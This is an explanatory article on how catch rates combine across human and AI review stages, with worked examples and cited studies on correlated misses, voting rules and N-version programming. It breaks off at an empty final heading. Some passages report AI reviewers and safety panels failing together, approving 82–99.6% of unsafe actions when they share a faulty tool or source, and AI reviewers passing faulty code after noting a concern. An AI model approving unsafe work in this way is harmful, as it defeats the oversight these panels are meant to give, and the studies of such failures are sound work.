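# How catch rates combine across human review stages and review loops in AI-assisted work

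## Review stages, catch rates and escapes

Work is often checked more than once before anyone relies on it. For example, a second nurse confirms a dose, or a colleague reads a programmer's changes before they go live. Every check misses some errors, and the reason to add another is to catch some of what the last one missed. It is hard to estimate how much the added check will catch. The usual method multiplies the miss rates of the checks together to estimate the share of errors that escape them all, and the result can be wrong by a wide margin.

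AI systems have made the question more urgent, because they produce drafts faster than people can read them. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Keeping up with the volume of code to review had become harder since AI-assisted writing arrived, according to 56% of them, while 22% said it had become easier. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks another firm through a push to double output, during which the load on each reviewer doubled. Errors may also be harder for reviewers to detect, because language models produce code that looks correct even where it is faulty, as Diomidis Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*.

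### A batch of 1,000 drafts

Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 items, such as letters, code changes or case summaries. Of these, 100 contain one error each and 900 contain none. An error is a fault that should keep the item from going out, whether or not a reviewer notices it. An AI checker screens every item, a person (Reviewer A) reads whatever the checker passes, and another person (Reviewer B) reads whatever A passes. Each of these is a review stage, in which one person or tool checks a piece of work and either passes or flags it. Flagged items leave the batch, and items that pass all three stages go out.

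| Stage | Errors arriving | Errors flagged | Catch rate | Sound items arriving | Sound items flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI checker | 100 | 60 | 60% | 900 | 100 | 11% |
| Reviewer A | 40 | 20 | 50% | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Reviewer B | 20 | 8 | 40% | 760 | 38 | 5% |

A stage's catch rate is the share of the errors reaching it that it flags, and its miss rate is the share it doesn't flag. Reviewer B receives 20 errors and flags 8, so B's catch rate is 40% and B's miss rate is 60%. The other 12 are escapes, meaning errors that remain in the released work, which here is 734 items.

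The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that a stage wrongly flags. Its denominator differs from the catch rate's, so a high catch rate can go with almost any false alarm rate. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) planted 65 defects in scientific code and added 69 defect-free changes as controls. Of the planted defects, 47 reached the review stage. Different AI models caught between 31 and 46 of those 47 and falsely rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 controls. The three models that caught the most defects also rejected the most controls. Human inspectors can also combine a high catch rate with many false alarms. In See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, 82 inspectors examined the kind of parts used in nuclear weapons. They rejected 85% of the defective items and 35% of the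 acceptable ones. On the batch of 1,000 drafts, those rates would stop 85 errors and 315 sound items.

Only a decision to stop the item counts as a flag, so passing a faulty item is a miss even if the reviewer names a concern. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on plausible but wrong code changes, reports 163 reviews that named a specific functional concern but passed the change anyway, and 106 that passed it with no concern.

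Reviewer A's catch rate of 50% also depends as much on A's place in the queue as on A. Given the full batch, A would flag 70 of the 100 errors, a miss rate of 30%. But A misses 20 of the 40 errors that the AI checker has already missed, which gives A a conditional miss rate of 50%. A conditional miss rate is the share of errors a stage misses among those an earlier stage has already missed. Reviewer B would also flag 70 of the 100 errors in the full batch, but misses 12 of the 20 that get past both the checker and A. Multiplying the three full-batch miss rates would predict fewer than four escapes, but there are 12.

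Gaps of this size are realistic. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* (Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues, 2010) models breast screening in which mammography misses 31% of cancers, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) misses 14%, and both miss the same 9%. MRI therefore misses about 29% (9/31) of the cancers that mammography missed, twice its ordinary rate. The paper uses values chosen to resemble real screening, but the 9% rests on only 3 cancers out of 33, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. Its warning against comparing a rate measured after another test with a rate measured alone still holds.

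The example starts with a known number of errors, but in real work people can only count the defects they detect, as course notes on software quality from the Rochester Institute of Technology point out. The usual denominator is therefore the defects a stage found plus those that turned up later. *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (Jones, 2011) uses a cutoff of 90 days after release. If the developers found 90 defects and customers report 10 more in that time, the process removed 90%. An organization that waits only 30 days gets higher figures for the same software. Errors that never surface are missing from the denominator, which makes the catch rate look higher than it is. In one breast screening trial that Ringham and colleagues cite, both tests missed 81 of 335 cancers, and those 81 were found only because the investigators had planned extra follow-up.

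### Figures that resemble a catch rate

Accuracy is the share of all items, sound and faulty, that a reviewer judges correctly. Someone who passes all 1,000 drafts without opening them judges the 900 sound ones correctly, and so is 90% accurate while catching no errors. The AI checker judges 860 correctly (60 errors flagged, 800 sound drafts passed), so it is less accurate, at 86%, even though it catches errors.

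In real screening programmes too, reviewers with similar accuracy can have very different catch rates, because faulty items are usually scarce. In *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program*, human graders looking for a diabetic eye disease in a second round of screening were 96% accurate and caught 57% of cases. A deep learning system was only slightly more accurate, at 97 to 98%, but caught 90%.

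Agreement between reviewers doesn't show how many errors they catch, either. If A and B each read the full batch, they might agree on 888 of the 1,000 items, and 16 of those could be errors that both passed. Two reviewers who pass every item agree perfectly but catch no errors. Disagreement is more informative because it shows that at least one reviewer is wrong about the item. Forster, O'Rourke and Shojania (2007), in *Combining ratings from multiple physician reviewers helped to overcome the uncertainty*, studied doctors who searched patient records for medical errors. The doctors' agreement was weak, and relying on a single reviewer tended to overstate how likely an error was. Using several reviewers gave more accurate results.

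The success rate of the step that produced the work describes only what enters review. The AI system drafts 900 of 1,000 items correctly, a success rate of 90%, so 100 errors enter review. If a better model raises the rate to 95%, 50 errors enter, and 6 escape instead of 12 even though the catch rates are unchanged. Jones records a project's "defect potential", the number of defects people put in, separately from the percentage they take out. Tests with planted errors can measure only the percentage taken out. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), a paper on workflows built from several AI components, notes that the share of faulty items has to come from natural work, because the experimenter sets that share in a planted-error test.

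### How reviewers combine

Reviewers may each judge every item without knowing the others' decisions, and a single flag may be enough to stop an item. *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025) describes this kind of blind inspection for aerospace, defence and luxury goods, where a missed defect is serious enough to justify the repeated effort.

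In a chain, by contrast, each reviewer sees the previous result. A check by someone who has already seen or heard the first reviewer's answer is a primed check. Reviewer A is slightly primed even without a written verdict, because A receives only items that the AI checker has passed. The counts in the example assume that this knowledge has no effect, in which case it does not matter whether the checks run one after another or all at once. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) shows this for pairs of medical tests. Unlike a laboratory test, however, a person can know the earlier result, and Spinellis points to evidence that people who receive an automated recommendation do less checking of their own.

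A majority vote stops an item when more than half of the reviewers flag it. The effect of the voting rule is easiest to see by holding the reviewers fixed. Let the AI checker, A and B all read the full batch separately, flagging exactly what they would have flagged before, and change only what it takes to stop an item:

| Rule | Errors stopped | Escapes | Sound items stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one flag stops the item | 88 | 12 | 178 |
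| Two flags out of three stop it | 72 | 28 | 11 |
| Only three flags stop it, so anyone may approve it | 40 | 60 | 1 |

Reviewers in the bottom row are no worse at catching errors than those in the top row. When any flag stops an item, an error escapes only if every reviewer misses it, so adding a reviewer can lower the number of escapes but can't raise it. When any reviewer can approve an item, an error escapes if even one reviewer misses it, so each added reviewer gives it another chance to get through. Adding reviewers has the opposite effect on false alarms, increasing them under the any-flag rule and reducing them when anyone can approve.

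Pokharel and colleagues calculated both effects for two COVID-19 tests in a population of 100,000 with 20,000 infections, assuming that the tests err independently. Retesting everyone who tested negative, and counting a positive on either test as an infection, found 19,400 infections but produced 3,952 false positives. Retesting only the positives, and requiring both tests to be positive, cut the false positives to 48 but missed 7,400 infections, compared with 2,000 for the better test alone.

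A workflow can follow the anyone-may-approve rule even if nobody chose it. In *Jev-LiteMAS*, a first screen sends suspect drafts to a fuller review by a language model and lets the others skip that review. If π is the share of items that are faulty and r is the screen's catch rate, a share π(1 − r) of all items is faulty and skips the fuller review. For the AI checker in the example, that is 0.10 × 0.40, or 40 items in 1,000, and the fuller review cannot catch them however good it is. This design saves reading time, so it would appeal to an organisation with too much to read.

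*The Two-Inspector Problem*, a modelling study from 1986, found that the method of combining two inspectors changed the system's performance by only 5 to 10%. This seems to contradict the results above, but the model first chose the best rewards and penalties for each inspector, which govern how readily an inspector rejects an item. Inspectors with the right incentives can offset much of the combining rule's effect. The table above holds their behaviour fixed, which is closer to what happens when a manager changes the approval settings without telling anyone to read differently. Maisano and colleagues favour a majority vote for groups that make moderate or frequent mistakes in both directions, because a unanimity rule made their inspection plans far too severe unless inspectors' error rates were very low.

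A review loop adds a correction step, in which someone repairs the flagged item and sends it back for review, possibly several times. An error can therefore be caught but not fixed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment checks in the American food assistance programme, gives AI an 80% chance of flagging a detectable error and a human reviewer an 80% chance of correcting a real error once it is flagged. Together the two steps remove 64 of every 100 detectable errors. At the same correction rate, about 70 of the 88 errors that the any-flag rule catches in the example would be fixed. The other 18 would remain after correction, more than the 12 that nobody caught, and they would also go out unless someone checked the repairs.

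A bad fix is a correction that fails or introduces a new error, and bad fixes make the remaining defects harder to count. Jones follows 5,000 software defects through four rounds of testing and assumes that 7% of repairs create a new defect. He reports 613 defects in the delivered product, but in three of the four rounds he subtracts the new defects from the number remaining. Adding them instead, with the same catch rates throughout, gives about 835.

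## The multiplication rule and what it assumes

Take three reviewers who check the same work in turn, with catch rates of 80%, 70% and 60%, and let 100 errors reach them. The first reviewer misses 20% of the errors, so 20 go on to the second. The second misses 30% of those, which leaves 6, and the third misses 40% of the 6, which leaves 2.4. (No batch contains 2.4 errors; the figure is an average over many batches.) The multiplication rule puts these steps on one line. If N errors enter and the miss rates are m₁, m₂ and m₃, then

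escapes = N × m₁ × m₂ × m₃ = 100 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 2.4

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Errors arriving | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Second | 70% | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Third | 60% | 6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

Together, the three reviewers catch 97.6 of the 100 errors, but the third catches only 3.6, mostly because few errors are left by then. Three reviewers who each caught 80% of the errors that reached them would find 80, 16 and 3.2. If the reviewers in the table worked in the opposite order, they would catch 60, 28 and 9.6, and 2.4 errors would still escape.

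Hospitals have used the same arithmetic to argue for having a second person check medication. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) recounts a calculation, published in 2005 by the medication safety organisation ISMP Canada, in which an independent double check cuts an error rate of 5% to 1 in 400. Since 1 in 400 is 5% of 5%, the calculation assumes that the checker misses 5% of errors. But the original 5% is how often the process goes wrong, and the checker's miss rate has to be measured separately. If the checker caught 70% of errors, the error rate would fall to 1.5%, or about 1 in 67.

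### The exact version

The rule uses each reviewer's ordinary miss rate on the full set of errors. The exact version replaces it with the conditional miss rate for every reviewer after the first:

escapes = N × m₁ × m₂|₁ × m₃|₁₂

Here m₂|₁ is the second reviewer's conditional miss rate after the first, and m₃|₁₂ is the third's after both. This formula always holds, because each factor is the share of the remaining errors that a reviewer misses. The simple rule is the special case in which each reviewer's conditional miss rate equals their ordinary one. In the batch of 1,000 drafts the two rates differ, so 12 errors escape instead of the 3.6 that the simple rule predicts.

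The same reasoning gives the value of a second reviewer, which is the share of the first reviewer's missed errors that the second catches. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (2026), a paper on auditing AI systems, expresses this as 1 − P(both miss)/p, where p is the first reviewer's miss rate.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared the simple rule with measured results on 560 test items that automated reviewers should have stopped. One pair of reviewers combined fixed text-matching rules, which missed 13.4% of the items, with an AI model, which missed 10.5%. The simple rule predicts that 1.4% of the items would get past both, and 1.3% did. Another pair combined two AI models that each missed 10.5%. The rule predicts that 1.1% would get past both, but 5.2%, or 29 items, did. By the formula above, the second model caught only about half of what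 the first had missed, although it caught almost 90% of the full set. The separate miss rates gave no indication of which prediction would be accurate. These were prepared test cases, and Yang counted an item as caught if a reviewer referred it to a person, so the exact rates may not carry over to other work.

Some designers of AI review systems already write the exact version down. Dehkalani, Shankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis*, describe a system in which one AI model answers questions from a clinical database, automatic checks test the answer, and a model from another company decides whether to accept it. They express the chance of accepting a wrong answer as a product of three factors:

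- the chance that the draft is wrong
- the chance that a wrong draft passes the automatic checks
- the chance that the validating model accepts a draft that is wrong and has passed those checks

They call the validating model independent in the operational sense that it is a separate model and did not write the database query. They note that this does not imply statistical independence. They have not yet measured the factors for the validation stage, so for now they can use the formula to decide what to measure but not to calculate an escape rate.

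### The premises

For the simple rule to give the number of errors in released work, it is enough that the following all hold:

1. Every error is equally catchable, so that a reviewer's miss rate is the same for each of them.
2. Misses are conditionally independent. For a given error, one reviewer's miss does not change the chance that another misses it.
3. Adding a stage leaves the effort at the other stages unchanged.
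4. A flag leads to a correct fix.
5. Nobody loses or overrules a flag.

Equal catchability and conditional independence together make the conditional miss rates equal to the ordinary ones, but neither is enough alone. If some errors are hard for everybody, the ones the first reviewer misses will be mostly hard, so the second reviewer will do worse than usual on them even if the two have no influence on each other. And even if all errors are equally hard to catch, the second reviewer may still miss more of them after hearing that the first found nothing wrong.

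Hospital guidance focuses on keeping reviewers from influencing each other. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* argues that two people who work independently are unlikely to make the same mistake. It warns nurses against holding up a syringe and a vial and asking a colleague to confirm that this is 5 units of insulin, since the question supplies the answer. According to *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, observers found that only about 1% of double checks were fully independent, even where nurses carried out more than 90% of the required checks. Even a fully independent check in ECRI's sense would not guarantee the result the multiplication rule predicts, because two nurses can misread the same smudged label without influencing each other.

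The multiplication rule assumes that reviewers work as carefully in the chain as they did when their catch rates were measured. An organisation may have measured each reviewer working alone, and a reviewer who knows that two colleagues will read the same draft may read it less closely. The measured rates would then be too high for the chain.

The remaining premises concern what happens after a reviewer notices an error. Whether fixes are correct matters only if flagged items return to the batch instead of being discarded, but lost flags matter in both cases. *Who Audits Whom* treats catching a fault and reporting it as separate events, and its model assigns reporting probabilities of 60%, 90% or 100% depending on how independent the auditor is. Those values are assumptions, but they are useful to try on the example. If each of the three reviewers reports 90% of the errors they notice, the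 working catch rates fall to 72%, 63% and 54%, and 4.8 errors escape instead of the 2.4 the rule predicts. If each reports 60%, 19.3 errors escape, almost as many as the 80% reviewer alone would let through if every flag were acted on.

### Bounds that need no premise about dependence

Often nobody knows how the reviewers' misses overlap, but their individual catch rates still limit how many errors can escape. Suppose three reviewers have catch rates of 80%, 70% and 60%. The best reviewer misses 20 of every 100 errors, so at most 20 can escape all three. All 20 escape if the other two reviewers also miss them, and none escape if the second reviewer catches them all. The joint catch rate can therefore be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

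The general form, which Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, set out for engineers who assess the risk of system failures, is

max(0, m₁ + m₂ + m₃ − 2) ≤ share that escapes ≤ min(m₁, m₂, m₃)

The mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that no tighter limits are possible without information about dependence. The upper limit depends only on the best reviewer, so adding a fourth or fifth reviewer who is no better than the first does not lower it, which makes a long chain harder to justify. The limits account only for dependence between reviewers. If reviewers become less careful or flags go missing, more than 20 errors can escape.

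Partial knowledge of how reviewers' misses are related narrows the range. Suppose an organisation is confident that its reviewers' misses are positively dependent, meaning that an error missed by one reviewer is more likely than average to be missed by the next. Every conditional miss rate is then higher than the ordinary one, so between 2.4 and 20 errors escape. The multiplied figure, 2.4, is then the best possible result, although people tend to present it as the expected one. Fewer errors can escape if the dependence is negative. For example, if one reviewer concentrates on the figures in a report and another on the names, each may be strongest where the other is weak.

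How quickly does the result move away from the product? For two reviewers, Ferson and colleagues give a formula that uses the correlation r between their misses (0 if the misses are unrelated, higher if they tend to coincide):

share that both miss = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

The 80% and 70% reviewers would both miss 6 errors in 100 if their misses were unrelated. A correlation of 0.2 between their misses raises that to 9.7. The same correlation increases shared misses by a larger factor when the reviewers are better. Two reviewers who each miss 5% of errors would both miss 1 in 400 if their misses were unrelated, but about 1 in 83 with a correlation of 0.2.

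### False alarms accumulate too

Each stage may also stop sound work. If three reviewers each wrongly flag 10% of the sound items they read, a sound item passes all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the chain stops 27.1% of sound items. In a batch with 900 sound items, the chain produces 244 false alarms, compared with 90 from one reviewer.

The third reviewer raises the most false alarms per error caught. Of 100 errors and 900 sound items, 6 errors and 729 sound items reach the third reviewer, who reads all 735, catches 3.6 errors and wrongly flags about 73 sound items. That is about 20 false alarms for each error caught. The first reviewer raised 90 false alarms but caught 80 errors.

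The obvious remedy for so many false alarms is to require agreement. Let the three reviewers all read the whole batch separately, with the premises above in force:

| Arrangement | Errors that escape (of 100) | Sound items stopped (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| The 80% reviewer alone | 20 | 90 |
| Three reviewers, any flag stops the item | 2.4 | 244 |
| Three reviewers, two must agree to stop it | 21.2 | 25 |

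The last row is the sum of the chances of every combination of reviewers that is enough to stop an item. For errors, the chance that all three flag is 0.336, and the chances that exactly two flag are 0.224, 0.144 and 0.084 for the three possible pairs. The total is 0.788, slightly lower than the best reviewer's catch rate alone, so the only benefit of adding the other two reviewers is a large cut in false alarms.

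Dependence changes both columns, and the direction depends on the rule. If any flag stops an item, overlap between reviewers lets more errors through but stops less sound work. When the reviewers object to exactly the same sound items, the chain stops 10% of them instead of 27.1%. If two must agree, complete overlap increases both escapes, from 21.2 to 30, and false alarms, from 2.8% of sound items to 10%. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) found an effect of this kind in panels of six AI reviewers. When the reviewers worked alone, the majority vote's false alarm rate was 13 percentage points higher than independence would predict. The average correlation between two reviewers' errors was 0.33.

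A shared fault can defeat an agreement rule almost completely. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated AI reviewers under a rule that allowed an action if two out of three approved it. Without a shared fault, the panel approved at most 1.3% of the unsafe actions. When there was a fault in something the reviewers shared, such as the information they retrieved or a tool they used, the panel approved between 82% and 99.6%. The formula for combining votes was still accurate to within about 1.1 percentage points when it used each reviewer's error rate with the fault present. Error rates measured under normal conditions would not have predicted the increase.

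### A current use of the rule

*Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) relies on the product of error rates to decide which work people can leave unread. The task is to turn scanned pages of French medical directories from 1887 to 1906 into database records, with fields for each doctor's name, address, consulting hours and so on. Two AI models from different companies read every field, so each in effect reviews the other. If their answers match, the system accepts the answer without human review. If they differ, a person compares both with the scan and decides. A second pair of models and a second person do the same work separately, and a final reviewer settles any differences between the two results.

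The main concern is silent errors, where both models give the same wrong answer. Yi bounds their frequency by the product of the two models' error rates. With measured rates of 8.7% and 4.4%, the bound is 0.087 × 0.044, or just under 0.4%, which Yi presents as fewer than 1 error in 250 accepted fields. The bound includes a safety margin, because two models that are both wrong will often give different answers and so trigger a disagreement.

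The margin does not replace the assumption of independence. Yi calls the bound strict, but it holds only if the chance that both models are wrong is no greater than the product of their error rates. Using models from different companies makes that more plausible but doesn't prove it. Without any assumption about dependence, the bound is the lower of the two error rates, 4.4%, which is eleven times as high as Yi's.

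The calculation also has two problems with units. The 8.7% and 4.4% are word error rates, which count wrong, missing and extra words per word of correct text, but the bound needs the share of fields that are wrong. A single wrong word makes a whole five-word address wrong. The product is also a share of all fields, while the claim is about accepted fields. The first pair of models agreed on about 82% of fields in the test, so even on Yi's figures the bound for accepted fields is closer to 1 in 210.

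For the complete system, Yi also multiplies the bounds for the two pairs. The second pair had error rates of 6.9% and 14.1%, so the product of all four rates is about 1 in 27,000. Yi tested the system on one directory page with 380 fields, against a transcription that two people had made without AI help and then reconciled. At 1 in 27,000, the expected number of errors on that page is 0.014, but there were two. Two errors are too few to estimate a rate, but they would be very unlikely if that prediction were right. Even if every model's error rate per field were double its word error rate, the expected number would be only about 0.2.

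Both errors were misspelled surnames. The accent in Douvillé is so faint that it looks like a speck of dirt. Both models in the second pair left it out, so their system accepted "Douville". In the first system, one model skipped the entry, and the person responsible accidentally left it blank. The mismatch between the two systems went to the final reviewer, who accepted "Douville". The name Taibout is hyphenated across two lines, and three of the four models read the hyphen as a letter, giving "Taitbout". The first pair agreed on that spelling. The second pair disagreed, and the person who had to decide also chose "Taitbout", so the two systems matched and the error passed.

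Yi attributes both cases to print so ambiguous that any reader, human or machine, would probably misread it in the same way. That explains why the models' errors coincided, although the people who made the reference transcription arrived at the right spellings. It leaves out that each error also raised a disagreement at some point, which a person then resolved wrongly. Yi's bound includes the four models' error rates but no term for human error, because it assumes that people correct every disagreement they see. The bound therefore requires both independent models and a correct decision after every flag. Correct decisions were harder to achieve in the test because the final reviewer had also made the decisions for the second system.

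Yi then used the method to produce 13,595 fields. The product of the four error rates implies about half an error in the whole set, while the error rate on the test page implies about 70. The true number may well be lower than 70, because Yi first removed columns on which the models often disagreed. Yi checked the set with an audit sample, a random sample of passed work that someone re-examines thoroughly. The sample's 60 fields, all ones the models had agreed on, contained no errors. A sample of that size can't confirm a bound of 0.4%, because even if 2% of the accepted fields were wrong, 60 fields would contain no errors about 30% of the time.

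## Errors that every reviewer finds hard

The multiplication rule treats every error as equally hard to catch. In practice, some errors are harder to catch than others, so reviewers who never communicate can still miss the same ones.

Suppose 100 errors, half easy and half hard, reach a chain of reviewers who each catch 95% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones. Each reviewer has an average catch rate of 60%, so multiplying the average miss rates predicts that 16 errors will get past two reviewers and 6.4 past three. The correct figures are 28.25 and about 21.1.

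| | Easy errors left | Hard errors left | Total left | Multiplication rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| After one reviewer | 2.5 | 37.5 | 40 | 40 |
| After two | 0.125 | 28.125 | 28.25 | 16 |
| After three | 0.006 | 21.09 | 21.1 | 6.4 |

The first reviewer removes nearly all the easy errors, so 37.5 of the 40 that remain are hard. The second reviewer misses 71% of those 40, but would miss only 40% of the full set. Almost every error that reaches the third reviewer is hard, so that reviewer misses close to 75% of them.

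In this example, a fourth reviewer would still catch about 5 more errors, slightly more than the 4 that the multiplication rule predicts, because so many remain.

### The Eckhardt-Lee result

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) derived a general relation for how often two programs fail on the same input when different people write them separately to the same specification. The same mathematics applies to review if errors replace inputs and reviewers replace programs.

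Let θ be the chance that a reviewer drawn at random from some pool misses a particular error. Let m be the average of θ over all errors, which is the ordinary miss rate. Two reviewers who work separately both miss that particular error with probability θ × θ, so the model assumes full conditional independence. The share of all errors that both miss is the average of θ² over the errors. To find it, write each error's θ as m + d, where d is the distance above or below the average:

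θ² = m² + 2md + d²

The distances average to zero, so the middle term disappears. The average of d² is the variance of θ. Therefore

share that both miss = m² + Var(θ)

In the example, m is 0.4, and every error is at either 0.05 or 0.75, both of which are 0.35 from m. The variance is 0.35², or 0.1225, so the share is 0.4² + 0.1225 = 0.2825.

A variance is never negative, so pairs of reviewers from one pool cannot, on average, do better than the multiplication rule. Eckhardt and Lee prove that such pairs match the rule only if θ is the same for every error, apart from cases that never arise in practice.

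Variation in how hard errors are to find matters most, in proportion, when reviewers are good. Suppose 5 of every 100 errors are hard, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of missing each hard error and a 1% chance of missing each of the others. The average miss rate is about 5%, but two reviewers both miss about 1 error in 31, instead of the 1 in 400 expected from the multiplication rule.

The average and variance of the miss rates determine how many errors get past two reviewers, but not how many get past three or more. For example, a different set of 100 errors might include 25 that nobody can catch, with each reviewer missing 20% of the other 75. The average miss rate is again 40%, and 28 errors get past two reviewers, almost the same as in the first example. After ten reviewers, however, fewer than 3 errors remain in the first example, while all 25 uncatchable errors remain in this one.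 It would be hard to tell the two sets apart in a trial with two reviewers. This comparison supports Eckhardt and Lee's doubt that a single correlation coefficient could capture this kind of dependence.

Overlap estimates are also too low when some errors are harder to find than others. These estimates infer the total number of errors from how many each of two reviewers found and how many both found.

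### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of how difficulty varies in real software. A year later, Knight and Leveson published a direct test of whether separately written programs fail independently, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They studied N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program and the system follows the majority of the outputs. Engineers already used pairs of such programs in aircraft and railway signalling, and some reliability calculations multiplied the programs' failure rates.

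Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million simulated inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program, which had already gone through several million tests.

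Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. A statistical test rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. When asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

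Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a prominent advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They argued that its student programmers had followed no prescribed development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment with six versions, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

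Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. In their own data, even faults in unrelated parts of the programs had caused failures together. Likewise, an error escapes review if both reviewers miss it, even if one was tired and the other didn't know the relevant rule. Knight and Leveson also noted that nobody had tested the UCLA programs for statistical independence.

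Knight and Leveson were defending their own work, so a repetition by other researchers is stronger evidence. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes one by a group led by Eckhardt at NASA, which included one of the critics. The group collected the same kind of data from 20 programs written at four universities, using a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

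The failure rates that Knight and Leveson tabulate in their reply show how much dependence can differ between two experiments that both reject independence:

| | Knight and Leveson | NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate of one version | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| Failure rate of a majority vote among three | 0.004% | 0.02% |
| The same vote if versions failed independently | about 0.00015% | about 0.01% |

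Voting still made the system much more reliable in both experiments. Knight and Leveson's three-version systems failed about 17 times less often than single versions, but they would have failed more than 400 times less often if the versions had failed independently. The NASA systems failed only about twice as often as independence predicts. (The last row follows from the average failure rates, and the published figures are rounded, so these ratios are rough.) No standard correction factor could have covered both experiments. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of this research, concludes that assessors need to find out how much dependence each system has, and that this is hard to do.

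### Reviewers with different weaknesses

The Eckhardt-Lee model draws both reviewers from the same pool, so on average they find the same errors hard. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended it to programs written by different methods. In terms of review, an error can now have one miss probability for reviewer A, θ_A, and another for reviewer B, θ_B. The result becomes

share that both miss = m_A × m_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

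The covariance is positive if errors that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B.

Suppose again that A catches 95% of one half of the errors and 25% of the other half, but B has the opposite strengths. For each error, one reviewer has a 5% chance of missing it and the other has a 75% chance, so 0.05 × 0.75 = 3.75% of errors survive, compared with 16% under the multiplication rule and 28.25% with two reviewers like A. If B instead catches 60% of both kinds, the covariance is zero and exactly 16% survive. The rule can be right even when errors differ in difficulty, as long as the two reviewers' chances of missing each error are uncorrelated.

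In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) thought such a favourable result unlikely for separately written programs but more plausible for methods of finding faults. They applied the model to an experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters excluded some participants, leaving 27 computer science students who had looked for faults by reading the code and 36 who had run tests. Each student examined two simulated programs, with eight planted faults in each.

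The methods had clearly different weaknesses in Program 2. One fault escaped 15% of the code readers but 94% of the testers, while another escaped 81% of the readers but only 28% of the testers. From the share of students who missed each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated how many faults would remain after two separate reviews:

| Combination | Program 1: faults left | Program 1: multiplication rule | Program 2: faults left | Program 2: multiplication rule |
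|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading twice | 23.5% | 17.0% | 25.3% | 19.3% |
| Testing twice | 28.2% | 22.3% | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| Reading once, testing once | 19.9% | 19.4% | 17.9% | 21.7% |

Repeating a method always left more faults than the rule predicts. Combining the methods left slightly more than predicted in Program 1, where the covariance was slightly positive, and fewer in Program 2, where it was negative. In both programs the combination left fewer faults than two rounds of reading, even though reading was the better method on its own. The students worked alone and nobody tested actual pairs, so these figures assume conditional independence. Each program had only eight faults, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the model than for predicting results elsewhere.

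Using two different review methods tends to catch more errors than repeating one. For any error, (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative, so 2 × θ_A × θ_B is at most θ_A² + θ_B². Averaged over all errors, this inequality means that using A and B once each leaves no more errors than the midpoint between the number left by using A twice and the number left by using B twice. If the two methods are equally good when repeated, combining them works at least as well as repeating either one, and better unless they find exactly the same errors hard. When one method is much better, repeating it may be best.

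The best choice also depends on which errors are present. In the railway experiment, readers missed 70% of faults that involved a particular rule for labelling train routes, while testers missed 29%. On all other faults, readers missed 33% and testers 55%. Littlewood and colleagues used these averages to predict results for a new program in which half the faults involve the labelling rule. Testing twice would leave 19.2% of faults, compared with 19.4% for one round of each method.

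That reversal probably comes from the averaging. The researchers note that treating every fault in a class as equally hard makes repeated use of one method look better than it is. When the variation between individual faults is included, testing twice leaves about 23% of faults undetected, and combining the methods is again better. An organisation that records catch rates only by broad type of error will likewise underestimate the benefit of using a different kind of reviewer.

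### Errors that AI models share

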